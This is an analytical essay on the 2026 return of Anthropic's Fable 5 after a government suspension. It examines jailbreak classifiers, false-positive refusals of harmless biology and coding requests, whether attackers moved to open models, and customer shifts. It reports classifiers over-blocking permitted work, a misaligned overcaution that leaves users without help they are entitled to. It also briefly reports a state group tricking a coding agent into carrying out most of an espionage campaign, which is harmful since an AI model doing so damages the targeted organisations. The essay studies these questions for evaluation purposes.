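Most companies don't need all five. A shop that uses a model to write product descriptions can wait for it to return or write them by hand. A hospital that uses one to sort urgent messages might reasonably pay for a second provider and a small local model, and also train its staff to sort the messages themselves.

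## Lifting a restriction and measuring its effects

When the original model returns, a customer who has switched to a fallback must decide whether to switch back. The model may not behave as it did before. For example, Fable 5 came back on July 1 under the same name but with a stricter filter.

### The case for bringing Fable 5 back

Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

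The 99% figure covers one technique. It doesn't show how well the classifier handles other jailbreaks, or even reworded versions of this one, and a filter usually does well on the kind of example it was built to catch. Anthropic also didn't give the number of attempts behind the figure. It would take about 300 attempts, all blocked, to claim a rate above 99% with 95% confidence. A few dozen variants that the developers had never seen would be a more useful test.

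CAISI may have tried such variants, but Anthropic reports only CAISI's general verdict. CAISI praised both the old and new safeguards, so its verdict is weak evidence that Fable 5 needed the new classifier before it could safely return.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. They can test the safeguards too, with help from Anthropic's staff.
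- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks quickly, and show them its reports on malicious users before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary common standard for security and testing.

These commitments mostly concern future models and did little to make Fable 5 safer on July 1, but they respond to officials' complaint that Anthropic hadn't taken them seriously enough. Anthropic describes the commitments as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals, so it is unclear how many the government asked for.

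Mythos 5 returned first, on June 26, for selected US organisations. Although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the government could approve each organisation that used it, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Anthropic then reopened Fable 5 on its own platforms, and the three cloud companies followed soon after.

Ending the export controls did not restore access for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June ban had also excluded cyber defenders from international partners. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit the rest of its Mythos partners. When it later released a successor, Mythos 5.1, it again gave access only to US organisations at first. A foreign security team could therefore have gone without the strongest model long after the order ended.

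### What returning users found

The new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that within days users complained about restricted coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions. The new classifier can explain the coding complaints, but the biology blocks dated from the original launch, and many users had had too little time in June to notice them.

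Anthropic regarded the behaviour the new classifier blocks as routine defensive work, and it had said that more false positives would frustrate customers. Its need to satisfy the government therefore explains the change better than its own tolerance for risk.

Anthropic later kept Fable 5 in subscribers' plans until July 12, five days longer than announced, so subscribers had the model for two more days in total than Anthropic first offered. A claim on social media that Anthropic withdrew the model again on July 2 is unconfirmed, and the extension makes it unlikely.

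### Loosening the filters

Anthropic has since relaxed several restrictions and published some figures:

| Time in 2026 | Change | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with broad filters | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | New classifier for the Amazon technique | Over 99% of uses of that technique blocked, but no figure for the extra false positives |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
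| By September | New cybersecurity filters in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code |

Anthropic gave the 5% launch figure as an average, and rates differ widely between users. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, quotes a tester who saw far more blocks on legitimate security work than that figure suggested. Prompts that mentioned CVEs, the standard labels for known software flaws, often went to Opus 4.8. The 5% is the share of sessions in which a safeguard triggers for any reason, although the tester called it a false-positive rate. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, so Anthropic's average and the tester's experience can both be accurate.

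A small test by a pseudonymous writer, seconds0, found an even sharper contrast between subjects. At launch, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The classifier blocked none of the questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, but all 15 in high-school biology. It blocked only 11 of 15 in virology, a more dangerous subject. With so few questions, that difference could be chance. The 36% figure depends on which subjects the writer chose and doesn't describe ordinary use.

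Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Biology requests, like penetration testing requests, are hard to filter because useful and dangerous ones can look alike. For example, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated parts of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

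To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones. It asked experts for comments, retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the rules, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The new classifier sends about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom, but questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to Opus 5. The update therefore helps patients and students much more than professional biologists.

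Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the same 85% figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, while the August announcement applied it to all biology requests that the system passed to a weaker model. The two quantities could have fallen by similar amounts, but a researcher comparing models would need to know which one Anthropic measured.

The 60% figure for cybersecurity has a similar problem. In one place Anthropic describes it as a drop in false positives, and in another as a drop in all interventions. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Some requests that the old filter blocked on purpose are now allowed, so the number of blocks can fall even if the classifier is no more accurate.

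It is also unclear whether Fable 5.1 blocks less than Fable 5 did at its June launch, because Anthropic hasn't published how much the July classifier increased interventions. If the classifier raised them to 2.5 times the launch level, a 60% cut would only return them to that level.

In June, Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities. By September, Anthropic openly allowed this, but still sent requests for exploit writing and penetration testing to its Opus models. This fits Anthropic's view throughout the dispute that finding flaws mostly helps defenders. July's tighter filter looks more like a temporary concession than a lasting change in Anthropic's approach, although the government may also have become more comfortable with the model.

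Professionals who pass vetting can regain some of the blocked uses. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to approved users through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another route, building Mythos models into the security products that hospitals and utilities already use. A hospital with no AI specialists would probably find this easier than applying for direct access.

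None of the published figures measures how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic had outsiders test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the highest level on its own severity scale. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that the testers found jailbreaks one level down. Without a rate for missed harmful requests, we can't tell whether an 85% or 60% cut in blocks came from a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one.

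### Whether attackers moved to other models

If blocked attackers switch to another model and do just as much damage, the restriction has displaced the harm without reducing it.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents run hacking tools and that security professionals originally built for authorised tests. The agency thought these attacks had become cheaper largely because people could combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October. CyberScoop's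 *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that private security companies are also tracking the rise.

The NCSC's findings are consistent with restrictions on the leading models pushing attackers to other tools. They don't establish it, because the NCSC reported which tools attackers used and not which they would have used without the restrictions. Many of them may never have tried Claude or ChatGPT.

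Price alone could explain much of the choice. Gordon (2026) reports in Fortune that DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of output from its V4 Pro model, compared with $50 for Fable 5. An attacker scanning thousands of websites for old flaws has good reason to pick a model that costs about a fourteenth as much, even if no provider blocks anything. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models were catching up and that hackers were getting used to working with AI. Both trends would have increased attacks even without any restriction.

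Illegal resale of model access is somewhat better evidence that restrictions matter. Someone who could open an account has less reason to buy access from a criminal, so the trade suggests that bans and identity checks keep some people out. But resellers may also attract customers by selling stolen access cheaply. And if they resell a leading provider's model, an attacker who buys from them avoids the identity check but still has to deal with the provider's classifiers.

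The June suspension is an unlikely cause of the rise, because Fable 5 had been back for two months when the rise began. The lasting filters and access limits are more plausible causes. How much the total number of attacks grew is also unclear. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on September 22 that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. Martin (2026) reported much the same about the exploitation of flaws in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* on November 3. Victims may have reported incidents late, or some criminals may have replaced their old tools with AI, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks more than the total.

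A restriction can also reduce harm even if every attacker switches to another model, as long as the substitute is worse. In July, the British and American testing institutes tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The best closed models completed it six or seven times in ten, though the testers had turned off those models' safeguards. If 100 attackers moved from a closed model that succeeds 65% of the time to one that succeeds 10% of the time, the number of successful first attempts would fall from 65 to 10.

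Persistent attackers could make up the difference. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

which is the same as one attempt with the stronger model. Repeated attempts take time and create more activity for defenders to notice, and the NCSC says these frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. Against a company that doesn't watch its network, though, the restriction might achieve little.

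Repeated attempts help less when the weaker model lacks the skill altogether, as Kimi K3 seemed to in the test on recent software flaws. Restrictions on the leading models therefore probably do more to prevent difficult new exploits than break-ins through old passwords and unpatched software. The attackers the NCSC described used old weaknesses, and the agency says ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it has seen.

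CEPA, a think tank, goes further and calls the June ban "irrelevant", arguing that it didn't address the real risks, such as the exploitable flaws in much commercial software. That criticism is fair for common attacks, but less convincing for the rare exploits that only the strongest models can write, because even a short delay might give defenders time to repair their systems.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. The gap can be short. Lawfare notes that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.5, came out only one or two months after the closed models it competed with and did well on structured security tasks, though it was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. A restriction that delays attackers by two months is useful if defenders spend that time patching, but otherwise the same attacks may just happen later.

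An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is evidence that some attackers want the leading hosted models. A state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and broke into a few of them. The group accepted the risk that Anthropic would notice, even though open-weight models were available. Blocking such a group probably hinders it, but one campaign isn't enough to tell how much.

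### Whether customers left Anthropic

Honest customers could also switch to other providers. The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis*, a 2026 post on a personal website, used OpenRouter's data to argue that Anthropic lost business to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. It measured each company's share of prompt tokens, the text that customers send to the models.

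The post emphasises that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% two weeks later. But launch weeks attract people who want to try a new model, so the week before is a fairer starting point:

| Company | June 2–8 | June 23–29 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 17.6% | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 22.1% | −6.8 |
| Google | 10.5% | 7.3% | −3.2 |
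| Tencent | 13.6% | 10.6% | −3.0 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 11.3% | −0.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 4.5% | +1.1 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 15.1% | +2.8 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0%, as published | 6.7% | +6.7 |

DeepSeek, Google and Tencent all lost more share than Anthropic, although no government had suspended their models. Anthropic's traffic grew by about 23% over the period, from 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week (19.1% of about 24 trillion) to 5.63 trillion in the last, a figure given in the post. The whole service grew by about a third.

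GLM's starting share of zero is also wrong. The post's daily table shows that an older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, roughly 1.8% of the total. GLM therefore gained about 5 percentage points in three weeks, which is still a lot.

The daily figures suggest that GLM gained mainly because Z.ai released a new model. GLM traffic fell just after developers lost Fable 5 on June 12, to 42 billion tokens on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and reached only 50 billion on Monday. It should have risen straight away if developers had moved to GLM because of that loss. On Tuesday, June 16, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens, then reached 600 billion the next day.

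The suspension may still have helped GLM-5.2. Developers who had just lost Fable 5 were perhaps more willing to try a new coding model, and GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much. But the two events came four days apart, so the weekly shares can't separate their effects. Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining share for a long time. Lawfare puts them at less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

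OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they pay for a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than a bank with a Claude contract. The data leaves out people who use Anthropic's own apps or buy its models directly or through a cloud company. Tokens are also a poor measure of revenue, since Anthropic can lose token share to a much cheaper model and keep most of its revenue. They don't measure work very well either. By the post's estimate, GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 uses 16,000, so a developer who moved the same work from GPT-5.5 to GLM could more than double the token count.

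Most importantly, the weekly figures stop on June 29, two days before Fable 5 came back, so they don't show whether developers who used GLM during the suspension returned to Claude afterwards. The post favours a prediction from a Reuters article of "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some work to GLM and keep using other models. The evidence fits that prediction but doesn't establish that the suspension caused any lasting loss of customers.

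### Measurements that would settle these questions

A provider could test a new classifier on three sets of requests: ones that use the reported technique, new variants written by outsiders, and a large sample of ordinary work. It would publish the share blocked in each set before and after the change, with separate figures for fields such as security and biology. The new classifier would be better if it blocked more of the variants without blocking more ordinary work, but it might only be stricter if it blocked more of both.

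Measuring whether attackers move to other companies' models requires data from several companies. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic can see misuse of only its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. A drop in Anthropic's account bans could therefore mean that attackers stopped, switched models or learned to hide.

Providers and hosting companies could compare misuse for several months before and after one of them tightens a filter. The most useful number would be the share of blocked misuse that reappears elsewhere. If a provider blocked 1,000 attacks a month and misuse of other hosted models rose to 600 attacks a month above the earlier trend, about 60% of the blocked misuse would have moved to those models. This comparison would miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, so investigators would also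 need to record which model each attacker used, where possible. They would need to count successful attacks as well as attempts, because a weaker substitute may lead to more attempts and less damage.

Anthropic already has most of the data needed to measure the effect on customers. It could compare the total Claude spending of businesses that used Fable 5 between June 9 and 12 with that of similar businesses that hadn't tried it, over the next six months. The two groups would have to be closely matched, because early adopters may switch models more often anyway. If spending fell in June and recovered in July, that would point to a temporary interruption. If it stayed below the comparison group's through December, that would be fairly good evidence that the suspension had driven some customers away.
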